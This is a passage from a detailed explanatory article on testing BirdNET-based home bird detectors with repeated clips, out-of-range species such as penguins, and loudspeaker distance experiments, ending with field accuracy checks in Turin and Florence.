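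In *Improving Sound Event Classification by Increasing Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fonseca, Ferraro and Serra (2021) shifted 1,000 one-second excerpts of everyday sounds, such as dripping water, by 10 milliseconds, a change most people wouldn't hear. The network's highest-scoring label changed for 18% of them, and the score of the original label moved by 0.078 on average. At 50 milliseconds the figures were 26% and 0.110. With two changes to the network's pooling steps, the 10-millisecond shift changed the top label only 7.5% of the time. *AaSP* (2025) found that small time shifts also changed the internal numbers of a newer type of audio network, and reduced this drift with a new training method.

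These results make alignment a plausible cause, but they don't show how strongly it affects BirdNET. Fonseca and colleagues used a much smaller network and shorter excerpts. Their average changes of 8 to 11 percentage points were smaller than the blogger's standard deviations of 15 and 18. However, his calls may have shifted by much more than 50 milliseconds.

The blogger's own scores don't settle the question. He gives three rows as an example of the pattern he saw. The first has ten scores, and the second has seven of them in the same order. The third also has seven scores, but with 34 in place of 91 and 83 in place of 72. If every copy had one fixed score, those two wouldn't have changed, and a call that scored 86% in the first row shouldn't be missing from the second. Alignment explains a repeated order only if every run starts at the same point relative to the windows. The rows may also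 be illustrative rather than actual results, since the first averages 76%, well above the averages he reported for either system.

Streaming the single clip 30 times removed both possible causes. Every stream used the same file, and if BirdNET-Pi began a new recording whenever the stream restarted, the call fell at the same point in the analysis window each time.

An owner could separate the causes by saving the 30 copies as an uncompressed WAV file and analysing it directly, with no overlap between windows. If the copies are exactly 33 seconds apart, every call falls at the same place in its window and all the scores should match. Spacing them 33.2 seconds apart changes only the alignment. If the scores then vary in a pattern that repeats every 15 copies, alignment alone can cause the variation. Running the 33-second version again as an MP3 would show how much variation compression adds.

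### Why 30 repeats count as one observation

A score of 30 out of 30 is weak evidence that a detector recognises chiffchaffs in general if every play used the same call. Suppose a detector recognises 60% of the chiffchaff calls in a garden. If the owner plays it 30 different calls, chosen at random and independently, the chance that it recognises them all is 0.6^30, or about 1 in 4.5 million. If the owner picks one call at random and plays it 30 times under identical conditions, the chance of a perfect score is 60%, because the other 29 plays repeat the first result and add no information about other calls.

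Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of plays, m is the number of plays per call, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results for one call are. ρ is 0 if those results are no more alike than results for different calls, and 1 if they are always the same. For one call played 30 times with identical results, the formula gives 30 / (1 + 29) = 1. Ten calls played three times each would count as 10. If small differences between the copies lowered ρ to 0.5, 30 plays of one call would still count as only about two.

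The comparison between the two programs has the same problem. BirdNET-Go's average was 14 points higher than BirdNET-Pi's. If the 30 results from each program were independent, that difference would be more than three times its standard error (the uncertainty due to chance), which would normally be convincing. But both programs ran the same model, and the test used one chiffchaff call. A different call, or the same call with different gaps, might have reversed the order. The blogger suspected that repeated tests could put either system ahead.

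Researchers who play recordings to live birds call this mistake pseudoreplication. *Sex roles in nest keeping*, an experiment on blue tits, used begging calls from only one brood and acknowledges that the birds might have been responding to that recording rather than to begging in general. It argues that blue tit parents can't tell broods apart by their begging. A detector's owner can't argue this, because classifiers often respond differently to different calls from the same species, as the nightjar classifier did. The usual remedy is to use several recordings. For example, *Reactions of wintering passerines to male calls of the European cuckoo* used three different calls from each of its two species.

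Reusing the same sound can also mislead researchers who test classifiers. *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance*, an experiment with loudspeakers, notes that its repeated evaluations share the same recordings. Saeed and colleagues examined a related problem by splitting their data in two ways. One split assigned short slices of sound at random, which can put neighbouring slices of one recording in both the training and test data. The other kept each recording's slices together.

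### Which faults a loop can reveal

The 30 matching detections do show that the path from file to log worked. The stream arrived, the program cut it into windows and ran the model, the chiffchaff detections passed the threshold and the range filter, and the program saved every one. An owner can keep the clip and play it again after each update. If the score is no longer 93.43%, something in the software, settings or file has changed. If only 28 detections appear, the program has probably lost some audio or filtered out some results.

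This test streamed a file as direct file input, with no loudspeaker, air or microphone, so the log would have looked the same with the garden microphone unplugged. The boxed phone, however, used its own microphone.

The choice of call also made success more likely. The clip came from a BirdNET-Pi that had already detected the bird, with a threshold that had been 0.8 in September, so the test excluded any faint or unusual chiffchaff calls that the system had missed. When the blogger tried recordings of species that his main system had detected above 80% only once in a day, the target species scored from 5% upwards and many other names appeared. He doesn't give the length of those files, and a clip longer than three seconds would produce several windows with different scores.

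A chiffchaff loop also doesn't test whether the detector rejects sounds that aren't birds. A detector could name the chiffchaff correctly 30 times and still mistake other noises for birds. The blogger never sees tawny owls in his garden, and although some of the "tawny owl" recordings are clearly of owls, he suspects that others are of a football team practising a few hundred yards away.

A fixed recording is still useful for comparing settings if it has enough variety. A writer for ZDNET found that BirdNET-Pi became much more accurate with 30-second recordings, but he judged this over a couple of weeks of live sound, when the birds and the weather could have changed too. Playing the same hour of garden sound under both settings would remove that problem. Someone would first have to listen to the hour and write down which birds call, to allow precision and recall to be calculated.

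After reading Connor Wood and Stefan Kahl's guidelines on BirdNET scores, the blogger similarly concluded that he should measure precision and recall instead of repeatability. He also decided that his chiffchaff clip was too easy for this, because a better setting can't raise a result that is already 30 out of 30. He needed recordings that BirdNET sometimes got wrong, with the species confirmed another way, and he paused his tests because he didn't have any.

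## Home tests with penguins and other birds that cannot be there

A program could produce a believable list of garden birds without using a microphone. BirdNET's *Creating Your Own Species List* gives sample checklist figures for the German city of Chemnitz. The great tit scores between 35 and 99 out of 100 all year round, and the chaffinch jumps from 48 to 70 around the start of March. A program that printed "great tit" every morning and added chaffinches in spring would be right on most days, and an owner who compared its list with the garden might never notice that it used no sound.

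Playing a penguin video is one way to rule out that the detector is just picking names from a list of likely birds, because no such list for an English garden would include a penguin. If "African penguin" appears in the log a few seconds after the video starts, the sound almost certainly triggered the entry.

However, BirdNET's range filter should keep the penguin out of the log, and the fake program would also log nothing unless it happened to print another great tit. The two programs give different results only when the filter is off.

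An owner who doesn't want to change the settings can get similar evidence from timing. Suppose a detector logs a chaffinch in one minute out of five without any playback. The owner picks ten well-spaced minutes at random and plays a chaffinch recording in each. If the playback has no effect on the log, the chance of a chaffinch being logged in all ten minutes is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million.

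### Recordings that owners have played

No hobbyist appears to have published the results of a penguin test. Most existing accounts involve ordinary birds, and the hobbyists usually wanted to check whether a new installation worked.

Core Electronics, an Australian electronics shop, publishes a guide to building a BirdNET-Pi. The guide's writer tested his new system by playing bird calls from YouTube videos, but he doesn't say which species he played or how many the system recognised. He learned more by accident, when the system mistook noise in his windowless office for an Australian brushturkey. He listened to the stored clip and confirmed that the detection was false.

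A member of the shop's forum describes a similar experience in *Use Sound to Identify Birds Species with a Raspberry Pi*. His detector first logged a pied butcherbird, from a recording. Later, on a trip to the bush, it logged a brushturkey inside his cabin. Both species live in eastern Australia, so a range filter would probably have accepted both detections.

In *What's that bird song?*, a Cornell Lab of Ornithology webinar about the BirdNET phone app, the host played a wood thrush song through his computer's speakers with the phone beside them. The app identified the wood thrush and marked the result "almost certain". When he turned the app's gain far up and played the song again, the spectrogram filled with solid yellow. Stefan Kahl, BirdNET's lead developer, explained that the signal was clipping because it was too loud for the system to represent. Black lines between the yellow patches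 suggested that the phone was also suppressing background noise. Many phones process sound to make speech clearer, and Kahl warned that this can remove bird sounds.

The Cornell Lab of Ornithology also uses playback as entertainment. In its *Bird ID Trivia*, a host shows photos or plays recorded songs over ten rounds, and an expert birder competes against the lab's Merlin app.

The most useful account for troubleshooting is of a test that failed. In June 2025, a contributor to *BirdNET discussion*, a thread on a home-automation forum, played bird sounds near a webcam's microphone and got no detections. BirdNET-Go had already logged a warning that it could find no audio capture device. He had followed ChatGPT's advice and set up the audio stream with an option that the add-on's maintainer had since dropped. Entering the stream in the web interface fixed the problem. Another contributor had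 traced his missing detections to a camera's faulty audio feed, and a different camera worked immediately.

Researchers detect penguins by sound with equipment made for the purpose. *Assessing a Domain-Adaptive Deployment Workflow for Selective Audio Recording in Wildlife Acoustic Monitoring* (Azziz, Lema and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a low-cost recorder that saves audio only when its built-in classifier detects something relevant. Even with a classifier chosen for penguins, the researchers had to deal with differences between the training sounds and conditions in the field. So a general bird classifier in a living room may well miss a penguin, even one it has a label for.

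### Choosing the bird

Before playing a recording, the owner should check that the classifier has a label for the bird. BirdNET V2.4 comes with a text file of its labels, each consisting of a scientific name, an underscore and a common name. Searching the file for "Spheniscus" will show whether it includes the African and Magellanic penguins, which belong to that genus. The phone app in the Cornell webinar covered only about 1,000 species from North America and Europe, so it probably had no correct label for either penguin.

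Some penguins suit the test better than others. *A penguin with an unconventional call inspires researchers to change how they study penguins* (2024) describes the courtship calls of male emperor penguins as long, slow bursts with lower tones than the females' calls. Phone speakers reproduce little bass, so part of the male's call may be lost. The African penguin has a loud, donkey-like bray, and BirdWeather notes that several related species make the same sound. If an African penguin video produces a "Magellanic penguin" detection, the species is wrong, but the sound has clearly reached the classifier.

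The detector's location also matters. Little penguins live on the coasts of southern Australia and New Zealand, according to BirdWeather's *Little Penguin*, so a range filter there might rightly keep the species as a possible detection. BirdWeather's *Magellanic Penguin* lists strays from as far away as El Salvador and Australia, but a few strays are unlikely to get a species past a filter based on how often birdwatchers report it.

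Testers can also use a northern cardinal, which is as out of place in a German garden as a penguin and has loud whistles that a small speaker reproduces well. Kahl said his team aimed for about 6,000 species because rarer birds had too few recordings for training. A common, often-recorded bird from another continent is therefore a fairer test of whether sound is reaching the detector than an obscure one.

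The recording should have no commentary, because a narrator's voice could get it removed from the log. BirdWeather automatically removes recordings in which the PUC's classifier detects a human voice, and BirdNET-Go has optional filters for speech and barking dogs.

### If the log stays empty

An empty log could mean that the range filter worked, that the penguin scored too low, or that no usable sound arrived.

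The threshold alone can greatly change the number of detections. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, gives BirdNET-Go's default threshold as 0.8, while *Birdnet-Analyzer and Audacity for Bird ID* gives 0.1 for BirdNET's own analysis program. BirdNET-Go's *File Analysis* (2023) lists 25 detections for a two-minute recording at a threshold of 0.1, including two of an engine. Only two detections, one chickadee and one junco, would remain at 0.8.

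Owners can also set BirdNET-Go to log a detection only if it repeats within 15 seconds, according to the project's README. With that option on, a single short bray may not be logged, however high it scores.

According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of BirdNET-Go*, typical network security cameras send audio sampled at 8 to 16 kHz, so the classifier receives nothing above 4 to 8 kHz. Many send stereo sound although only one channel carries the microphone's signal, and mixing the two channels can weaken detection. A faulty update in May 2026 stopped stereo streams from producing detections. Owners could recognise the fault because the sound played slowly and the top third of the spectrogram was black.

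BirdNET-Go's five-minute log summaries help separate these causes. They include average and peak sound levels, the percentage of the signal that is zero or clipped, the highest confidence score, and the current threshold. If the sound level rises during the video and the highest score is 0.74 against a threshold of 0.8, the penguin, or something else in the room, probably scored just below the threshold. If the level doesn't change, the owner should check the microphone or the stream first.

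### If the log shows a penguin

A penguin in the log usually means that sound is reaching the classifier and that the range filter is off or too loose. If the owner has turned the filter on, a penguin can reveal a fault, and BirdNET-Go's release notes for June 2026 describe two. The default settings let detections from Perch, the optional second model, bypass the range filter. Removing Perch or BirdNET V3.0 could also leave behind old settings that turned the filter off, with no warning in the web interface. Without a test, an owner might not have noticed until an absurd species appeared.

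Owners sometimes loosen the range filter. In *red-backed shrike detection threshold*, CountryTec describes creating a habitat for that bird and then finding that BirdNET-Pi's range filter excluded it. Lowering the filter's threshold to 0.0005 admitted the shrike but also brought many unwanted detections. Other programs log unlikely species on purpose. BirdCAGE, another hobby program, gives the least likely species an "alert" and stores a recording, according to *Detection Filters*, a page in its documentation.

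A penguin label doesn't prove that the penguin video caused the detection. With the filter off, the classifier can label any noise as any bird on its list. BirdNET-Go's sample results seem to include such a mistake. The recording contains blue jays, juncos and house finches, all North American birds, but the classifier labelled one three-second window as a hawfinch, which lives in Europe and Asia, with a score of 0.20. It labelled the windows on either side as house finch, so it probably confused one finch with another.

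### If the log shows a local bird

If the log shows a goose or an owl during the penguin video, the classifier may have given the penguin the wrong name. Owners report that particular noises tend to get particular names. In *Bird Regional Exclusions & False Positive Management* (2022), josefdlange complained that police sirens often appeared as common loons. Another owner replied that reversing alarms appeared as northern saw-whet owls, barking dogs as barred owls, and children playing as swans. He gave no counts, and the classifier was older, so his examples show what kinds of error to expect but not how often they happen.

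A high confidence score doesn't rule out such an error. In *How should I interpret BirdNET results*, a forum thread, someone who has used BirdNET in many Spanish habitats reports that it wrongly detected little owls with 99% confidence.

The other possibility is that a live bird called while the video was playing. Suppose a detector logs wood pigeons at random times, 20 an hour on average. It will log an average of one during a three-minute video, with a 63% chance of logging at least one. A single wood pigeon detection during the video is therefore no evidence that the penguin caused it.

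The owner can test whether the penguin video or a real wood pigeon is triggering the detector by running ten three-minute periods with the video and ten in silence, in random order. If the detector reports a wood pigeon in nine of the ten video periods and only two of the silent ones, the penguin is probably responsible. If the video made no difference, a result at least that lopsided in the same direction would occur about once in 365 experiments. Listening to the stored clips is quicker when the penguin and the pigeon are easy to tell apart.

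### A sequence of trials

The order of the trials matters, because each one is easier to interpret once the earlier ones have worked.

The owner starts by listening to a stored clip from any recent detection. It should sound like the place where the microphone hangs, at normal speed and without heavy distortion. Kahl's rule for the phone app also applies here. If a person can hear a bird, it should be visible in the spectrogram, and if it isn't, BirdNET usually can't detect it.

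Next, the owner plays a clear recording of a common local species from about a metre away, at the volume of a normal conversation. The range filter should accept the bird, so a detection at the right moment shows that the system works from the microphone to the log. If no detection appears, it is reasonable to move the speaker or change the volume once or twice, but the owner should write down every attempt, including failures.

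The third trial feeds the same file directly to the classifier. BirdNET-Go has a command for this, which writes a score for each three-second window to a text file. It works best with WAV files recorded at 48 kHz, because its simple conversion from other rates reduces accuracy. If the file scores 0.9 directly but 0.4 through the loudspeaker, the loss probably comes from the speaker, the room or the microphone, although the score can also change if the call falls differently across the windows. If the file scores 0.4 both ways, the owner should try another recording before blaming the equipment.

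The fourth trial uses no bird sounds. The owner first plays a silent file through the loudspeaker, so that any hum from the speaker is still present, and then plays sounds such as speech, a vacuum cleaner, a squeaking door and a siren. The detector should log nothing, or a label such as "engine" or "siren" if the software displays those. If it logs a bird, the stored clip should show whether a live bird was calling.

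The owner plays the penguin only after the silent file and the noises, once with the range filter off and once with it on. Instead of turning the filter off, the owner can add the penguin to a custom species list, but the name must match the label file exactly. The silent file and the noises are worth repeating with the filter off, since many more wrong names can then appear.

| Filter off | Filter on | Likely explanation |
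|---|---|---|
| Penguin | Nothing | The classifier and the filter both work |
| Penguin | Penguin | The filter is disabled or too loose |
| Nothing | Nothing | The penguin has no label or scores below the threshold |
| Penguin and goose | Goose | The filter removed the right name and left a wrong one |
| Goose | Goose | The classifier confused the penguin with a goose, or a goose called both times |

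The third row applies only if the detector logged the local call in the second trial. Otherwise, a dead microphone would explain the two empty logs just as well.

An owner can also run the penguin comparison on a file, without touching the live detector, by using birda, a companion program to BirdNET-Go. According to birda's *Species list usage*, the program allows every species if it has no location or species list. With a latitude, longitude and date, it keeps only the species that the range model predicts there. Running the penguin file both ways shows what the filter should do. Coordinates take priority over a list, so if the owner supplies both, birda ignores the list, including any penguin on it.

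The file comparison uses a separate run of birda, so it can't find a fault in the live detector's settings, such as the leftover settings that disabled BirdNET-Go's filter. The loudspeaker trial is still necessary for that.

### How many clips are enough

One penguin detection with the filter off can show that sound reaches the classifier, if the silent file and the noises produce no penguin detections. Showing that a detector rarely makes mistakes takes many more trials, each with a clip from a different recording.

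Suppose an owner plays 30 independent clips of household noise and the detector logs no birds. If the true false-positive rate is p per clip, the chance of 30 clean results is (1 − p)^30. The highest rate that still gives a clean run at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

With no false positives in 30 trials, the false-positive rate could therefore still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. If one of the 30 clips had caused a false positive, the limit would be about 15%. To lower the limit to 1%, the owner would need 299 clips without a false positive.

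The same calculation applies to successes. A detector that correctly identifies 30 out of 30 different robin recordings could still miss up to 9.5% of similar recordings.

Even a low false-positive rate can matter because a detector runs all day. It scores 28,800 three-second windows in 24 hours if the windows don't overlap. Suppose one noise window in 1,000 produces a false positive. A test of 30 clips, each filling one window, would then have a 97% chance of producing no false positives, but the same detector would log about 29 of them in a day of similar noise.

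These limits apply only to sounds like the ones in the test. Testing with thirty clips of vacuum cleaners gives little evidence of how the detector will respond to children playing. An owner who knows which noises are common near the microphone should record several examples of each, at different times, and test the detector with those recordings.

### Disturbing birds and false records

The tests are best run indoors with the windows closed. Indiana Public Media's *Birdsong apps can be confusing for real birds* explains that repeated calls from an apparent rival or mate can stress territorial birds and distract them from feeding and nesting. It cites a warning from the Dorset Wildlife Trust that playback can waste nightjars' time in the breeding season. Some researchers think strict caution is premature and that habitat loss and invasive species are more pressing threats.

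The local recording in the second trial is probably a bigger concern than the penguin, since a garden robin has little reason to treat a penguin as a rival. If robin song is played outdoors, a live robin may also answer and be detected itself, which would spoil the test.

Owners should also turn off uploads before they start a test. A BirdNET-Pi installed with Core Electronics' instructions doesn't send detections to BirdWeather's public map unless the owner sets that up, and BirdNET-Go keeps its data local by default. A PUC needs more care because BirdWeather's servers analyse its sound.

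Phone apps can pass test sounds on to researchers. At the time of the Cornell webinar, the BirdNET app had collected about 20 million submissions. Kahl's team removed duplicates, recordings with human voices and low-scoring results, and used the remaining 5 million or so to study migration, including that of common cranes across France. A clean crane recording played to a phone could pass all these checks. A few such tests would hardly change a map with millions of observations, but a single false record of a rare bird could mislead anyone studying the birds of one place.

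Playback tests can also affect the owner's records and settings. BirdNET-Go can send alerts for species it has never detected, so a penguin recording may set one off. If its automatic threshold adjustment is on, repeated playback of a robin might leave the robin's threshold changed after the test. Turning the adjustment off beforehand avoids this. Noting the start and end times makes the test detections easier to find and delete afterwards, so that the penguin doesn't stay on the garden's yearly list.

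## Controlled experiments with loudspeakers

A playback test at home usually uses one speaker in one spot. On the morning of 2 August 2026, Hasmik Gharibyan and Bhaskar Krishnamachari of the University of Southern California played recordings at seven distances outdoors in Glendale, near Los Angeles. Their preprint, *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance*, reports how well BirdNET identified 20 bird recordings played 1 to 48 feet (0.3 to 14.6 metres) from a microphone, a range that would fit in many gardens.

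The 20 species all live around Los Angeles. The researchers took one ten-second excerpt per species from the Macaulay Library, the Cornell Lab's archive of wildlife recordings. They filtered out frequencies that the call didn't use, silenced the gaps between calls and set the calls in every excerpt to the same average level. A JBL Boombox speaker played all 20 excerpts in sequence, and a recorder that the researchers had built saved one continuous file per distance. The recorder captured frequencies up to about 17.9 kHz, higher than BirdNET uses.

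BirdNET scored the files in three-second windows. Gharibyan and Krishnamachari kept only windows that overlapped a call by at least a quarter of a second. They averaged each species' scores over those windows, counting only the top five scores in each window. To measure top-1 accuracy, they marked an excerpt as correct if the right species had the highest average.

The table shows the number of correct excerpts with and without the location set to Los Angeles. The last column is the drop in sound power that distance alone should cause, 6 decibels (dB) each time the distance doubles.

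| Distance | Correct out of 20, no location | Correct out of 20, with location | Measured drop since 1 foot | Expected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 foot | 19 | 19 | – | – |
| 4 feet | 20 | 20 | 11.1 dB | 12.0 dB |
| 8 feet | 19 | 20 | 11.2 dB | 18.1 dB |
| 12 feet | 20 | 20 | 17.5 dB | 21.6 dB |
| 24 feet | 19 | 20 | 23.5 dB | 27.6 dB |
| 36 feet | 18 | 19 | 25.4 dB | 31.1 dB |
| 48 feet | 16 | 18 | 44.1 dB | 33.6 dB |

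Accuracy was 95–100% up to 24 feet and 80–90% at 48 feet. Filtering by location presumably helped by removing species from other regions that had scored higher than the correct one. All 20 species were local, so the filter was unlikely to remove a correct answer.

The average score for the right species fell much more, from about 0.78 at 1 foot to 0.33 at 48 feet. An excerpt can still count as correct at such a low score if the other species score lower. For example, the right bird might score 0.60, 0.25 and 0.14 in three windows, an average of 0.33, while the next species scores 0.30 in one window and zero in the others. The excerpt counts as correct, but a garden detector with a threshold of 0.7 logs nothing. At 48 feet, such a detector would probably have missed many of the excerpts that the researchers counted as correct.

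Before going outdoors, the researchers had also fed the excerpts directly to BirdNET's web demo. The correct species scored 77% on average, almost the same as at 1 foot from the speaker. They caution that the two figures aren't directly equivalent, partly because the demo also scored the silent gaps. Still, the results don't suggest that the loudspeaker lowered scores much at close range. Scores varied far more between recordings. In the demo, the black phoebe scored 99.9%, while the northern mockingbird, which imitates other birds, scored 23.2%.

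The 48-foot result is less reliable than the others. Moving the speaker from 36 to 48 feet should have lowered the measured power by 2.5 dB, but it fell by 18.7 dB. Background noise can't explain this, since it would make the drop look smaller. The speaker's aim or the recorder's position may have changed. The researchers may also have misplaced some excerpts when they cut up the faint recording, because they had to choose the search regions by eye. A single recording at that distance is not enough to determine how much of the lost accuracy was due to distance.

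The speaker was also fairly quiet. It averaged 66.8 dBA (decibels weighted for human hearing) at 1 foot, equivalent to about 56 dBA at 1 metre, which is slightly below normal conversation. Many songbirds are much louder. Without extra losses from air and trees, a source 18 dB louder reaches the microphone at the same level from eight times as far away. The 48-foot playback may therefore have been as faint as a loud live bird more than 100 metres away.

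### Longer distances and different recorders

Gharibyan and Krishnamachari report that Cristian Pérez-Granados (2023) tested BirdNET over longer distances, playing the calls of three species from 10 to 150 metres away. Mean recall was 92.2% at distances up to 50 metres and 34.9% beyond. A detector that recognises a robin recording from across the lawn could therefore miss most of the robins a few gardens away. Results differed between species, but not significantly between types of recorder.

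In *A comparison of bird sound recognition performance among acoustic recorders*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2024) played recordings of four bird species to six recorders in Guangzhou, China, at five distances and from three directions. The species ranged in pitch from the Indian cuckoo, at 1–2 kHz, to the grasshopper sparrow, at 6–11 kHz. BirdNET's overall accuracy was 40.1% higher in grassland than in forest, and significantly higher within 50 metres than beyond.

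The two findings on recorders may not conflict. In their statistical model, Huang and colleagues found much weaker evidence for an effect of the recorder than for effects of distance, vegetation, direction or species. The differences between recorders also varied with the species. An experiment with three other species and different equipment could easily miss such an effect.

Accuracy fell significantly when the speaker was behind the recorder, even though all six recorders had omnidirectional microphones, which should pick up sound equally well from every side. The recorder's body or its mount may have blocked some of the sound.

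Moving a speaker changes the loudness, the echoes and the balance of pitches at once. In *Enhanced Birdcall Detection Using Multidirectional Beamforming and Automated Source Selection*, Ikhwanuddin, D’Olne and colleagues (2025) changed only the loudness. In a laboratory with 31 loudspeakers, they played a blue tit call 124 times at each of several levels against a forest soundscape, and ran BirdNET V2.4 with a threshold of 0.4. With a single microphone, BirdNET detected 100 of the 124 calls when call and background were equally loud. It detected 74 when the call was 10 dB below the background, 8 at 20 dB below and none at 30 dB below.

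Over open ground, sound gets about 10 dB quieter when the distance triples. If the laboratory pattern holds outdoors, a detector that usually reports a bird at 30 metres could miss it almost every time at 100. That would fit the steep fall in recall that Pérez-Granados found, although the laboratory results come from one call.

Ikhwanuddin and colleagues also tried beamforming, which combines several microphones to favour sound from one direction. They ran BirdNET on 31 directions and kept the highest score, which raised detections from 8 to 55 when the calls were 20 dB below the background. But keeping the highest of 31 scores also makes noise more likely to pass the threshold. The published counts cover only the blue tit calls, so the increase in false positives is unknown.

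### How a call changes on its way to the recorder

Somervuo, Lauha and Lokki (2023), in *Effects of landscape and distance in automatic audio based bird species identification*, measured how landscape affects sound. In an open field and two forests in southern Finland, they played a 19-second tone that rose from 50 Hz to 20 kHz and recorded it from 5 to 90 metres away with AudioMoths, which are small, inexpensive recorders. From these recordings they calculated impulse responses. An impulse response is what the recorder would pick up if the loudspeaker made one sharp click. In a forest, the click is followed by weaker reflections from trees and the ground.

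A program can use the impulse response to make any song sound as if it had crossed the same forest. It treats the song as a series of clicks, replaces each click with a copy of the impulse response scaled to that click's strength, and adds the copies together. Suppose a short call consists of two measurements, 2 and 1, and the impulse response is 1, 0, 0.5, meaning the direct sound followed two steps later by an echo at half strength. The first measurement produces 2, 0, 1. The second produces 1, 0, 0.5, starting one step later. Added together, they make 2, 1, 1, 0.5, so the call now lasts twice as long and fades out instead of stopping abruptly.

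In the measurements, sound power fell by about 6 dB for each doubling of distance, as it would in open space. High pitches faded faster than low ones, most clearly at 90 metres, and the fine detail of a chaffinch's song blurred in the spectrogram. The AudioMoth's waterproof case also weakened sound below 2 kHz. In playback, a compressed file or a small speaker with little bass can add further losses before the sound reaches the air.

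Much of what identifies a bird can survive all this. BirdNET's rescaling compensates for the lower volume, but it also amplifies the background noise. The order and timing of the notes change little over short distances. In Gharibyan and Krishnamachari's spectrograms, the rhythm of the Anna's hummingbird call was still visible at 36 feet, although the upper part of the call had weakened. In recordings clear enough to measure, the upper edge of the sound had typically dropped by only 109 to 360 Hz at distances from 4 to 36 feet.

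Training also affects whether a classifier still recognises the altered call. Somervuo and colleagues used their own network rather than BirdNET. They trained it to recognise 101 Finnish species, first on ordinary recordings and then on versions with the effects of each landscape added. They tested it on 2,020 other recordings with the same effects added.

| Test recordings | Ordinary training | Training with that landscape's effects |
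|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.4% | – |
| Open field | 77.2% | 87.3% |
| Young forest | 52.0% | 87.9% |
| Old forest | 48.1% | 86.1% |

The network's design and the species were the same in both columns, so the gain came from the training data. Simulated test sounds might favour a network trained on simulations, but when the researchers played 202 of the recordings through a real loudspeaker in the young forest, every network trained with landscape effects did better than the ordinary one.

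The researchers couldn't explain why accuracy fell more with distance for some species than for others. Distance hardly affected accuracy for the grasshopper warbler or the black woodpecker, while accuracy for the blackcap and the long-tailed duck fell in all three landscapes. The average pitch of a species' call didn't predict how much it fell. An owner therefore can't assume that a detector will miss high-pitched birds first, even though high pitches fade faster.

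### The app that recordings confused

The makers of Song Sleuth, an older identification app, advised against testing it with recordings. A user had played bird songs on a computer at home and got only wrong names. The makers replied, in Sibley Guides' *I tried Song Sleuth at home with some recorded bird songs*, that the app is designed for live birds outdoors and that a digital recording is "different enough to confuse the app". Their reply is undated and gives no test results.

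Wildlife Acoustics, which makes sound recorders for researchers, published the app. *Song Sleuth* (McCreary, 2017) described it as the first of its kind. The app covered just over 200 North American birds, and Outdoor Sports Wire described its software as similar in concept to speech recognition.

The digital format can't be the reason by itself, because a phone also converts a live bird's song into digital data. Song Sleuth's method of analysing sound may matter more. According to Sibley Guides' *What are the best ways to maximize the accuracy of Song Sleuth?*, the app worked best with at least half a second of typical background noise before the song. It then drew a box around the strongest signal and analysed only that part. A recording that begins with the song, or with a burst of its own hiss, might disrupt this. BirdNET doesn't need a quiet introduction, and it scores the whole window.

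The setting may also matter. The same advice refers specifically to indoor playback, where walls add echoes, and the user's computer probably had small speakers. Gharibyan and Krishnamachari used a large speaker outdoors.

Some of the wrong names may have had nothing to do with playback. The app also gave poor results outdoors, when a writer for the Santa Fe Reporter took it on a walk with the Wildlife Acoustics product manager. Most of the results were rock pigeons and humans, although the birds were rather quiet that day and "human" may often have been right, since the app could recognise people.

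BirdNET correctly identified at least 19 of the 20 excerpts at every distance up to 24 feet, so the warning doesn't apply to it, though it may well be true of Song Sleuth. Playing the same songs to both programs, indoors and outdoors, would show whether the software or the room causes the difference.

### Live birds, familiar recordings and missing noises

In an outdoor playback test, a live bird's call can be counted as a successful detection of the recording. Gharibyan and Krishnamachari write that house finches, Anna's hummingbirds and mourning doves may have been calling during their experiment, perhaps in response to the speaker. At 48 feet without location data, 16 of 20 answers were correct. If those 16 included all three species, and all three detections came from live birds, only 13 came from the speaker.

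Researchers can avoid this problem by playing calls of birds that don't live nearby. *Experimental test of birdcall detection by autonomous recorder units*, which compares recorders with human listeners, used the calls of two kiwi species in an area where neither was known to live. Huang and colleagues' use of the grasshopper sparrow in Guangzhou had the same benefit, intended or not, because the species lives in the Americas. Researchers can also work out where each sound came from, which rules out the speakers as the source of any song from elsewhere. *A fully automated framework for acoustic identification and localization of terrestrial wildlife* describes a test with loudspeakers at known points in a grid of nine recorders spaced 50 metres apart.

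Playing recordings that a network was trained on could also inflate the results, because the network may recognise them more easily than new recordings of the same species. The Cornell Lab develops BirdNET and runs the Macaulay Library, so some of the 20 excerpts may come from BirdNET's training data. Huang and colleagues took their calls from Xeno-canto, another source of BirdNET's training recordings. Somervuo and colleagues reduced this risk by training their network on Macaulay recordings and testing it on Xeno-canto recordings.

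The Glendale experiment is also smaller than its 560 evaluations suggest. The researchers ran BirdNET on 140 recordings, all of the same 20 excerpts, using four combinations of location and date for each. Even if those excerpts were a random sample of local bird sounds, 16 correct out of 20 would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 56% to 94%. But the researchers chose clear excerpts with little background noise, so accuracy on ordinary calls is probably lower.

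None of these experiments tested whether BirdNET rejects sounds that aren't birds. Top-1 accuracy couldn't measure this, because some species will score highest even when the sound is a squeaking hinge.

The Glendale recordings could provide a small test of whether BirdNET rejects background sound. The sequence had five seconds of silence between excerpts, about 11 minutes in total over the seven distances, and the scoring left those gaps out. Running BirdNET on the gaps would show which species it reports from background sound alone, although someone would first have to listen for live birds.

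## Field checks of what detectors report

Researchers in a loudspeaker experiment know which species is on the recording because they chose it, but after a detector has run in a park for weeks, someone has to listen to the clips to check each name. Researchers from the University of Turin did this with recordings from Turin and Florence, and couldn't confirm more than half of the species that BirdNET had reported.

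### Turin and Florence

Valeria Ferrario is the first author of both papers on this work. *Listening to the city*, in Remote Sensing in Ecology and Conservation, measures how often BirdNET was right. *Decoding the noise*, in the Journal of Ornithology, looks for the causes of its errors. According to the Italian news site MeteoWeb, the researchers put 15 recorders in Turin's parks and green spaces and 11 in Florence's in May and June 2024. Each recorder saved the first ten minutes of every hour, day and night, producing over 4,000 recordings in all. For each species that BirdNET named, the team listened to up to 500 three-second clips, for a total of more than 30,000. When a name was wrong, they tried to identify what had made the sound.

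| | Turin | Florence |
|---|---|---|
| Detections that were right | about 7 in 10 | almost 8 in 10 |
| Species reported | 113 | 136 |
| Species confirmed | 48 | 65 |
| Share of species not confirmed | 58% | 52% |

The first row applies when BirdNET had the location and time of year. It is unclear whether BirdNET also had this information for the species counts. If the counts come from unfiltered runs, applying the range filter would have shortened both lists.

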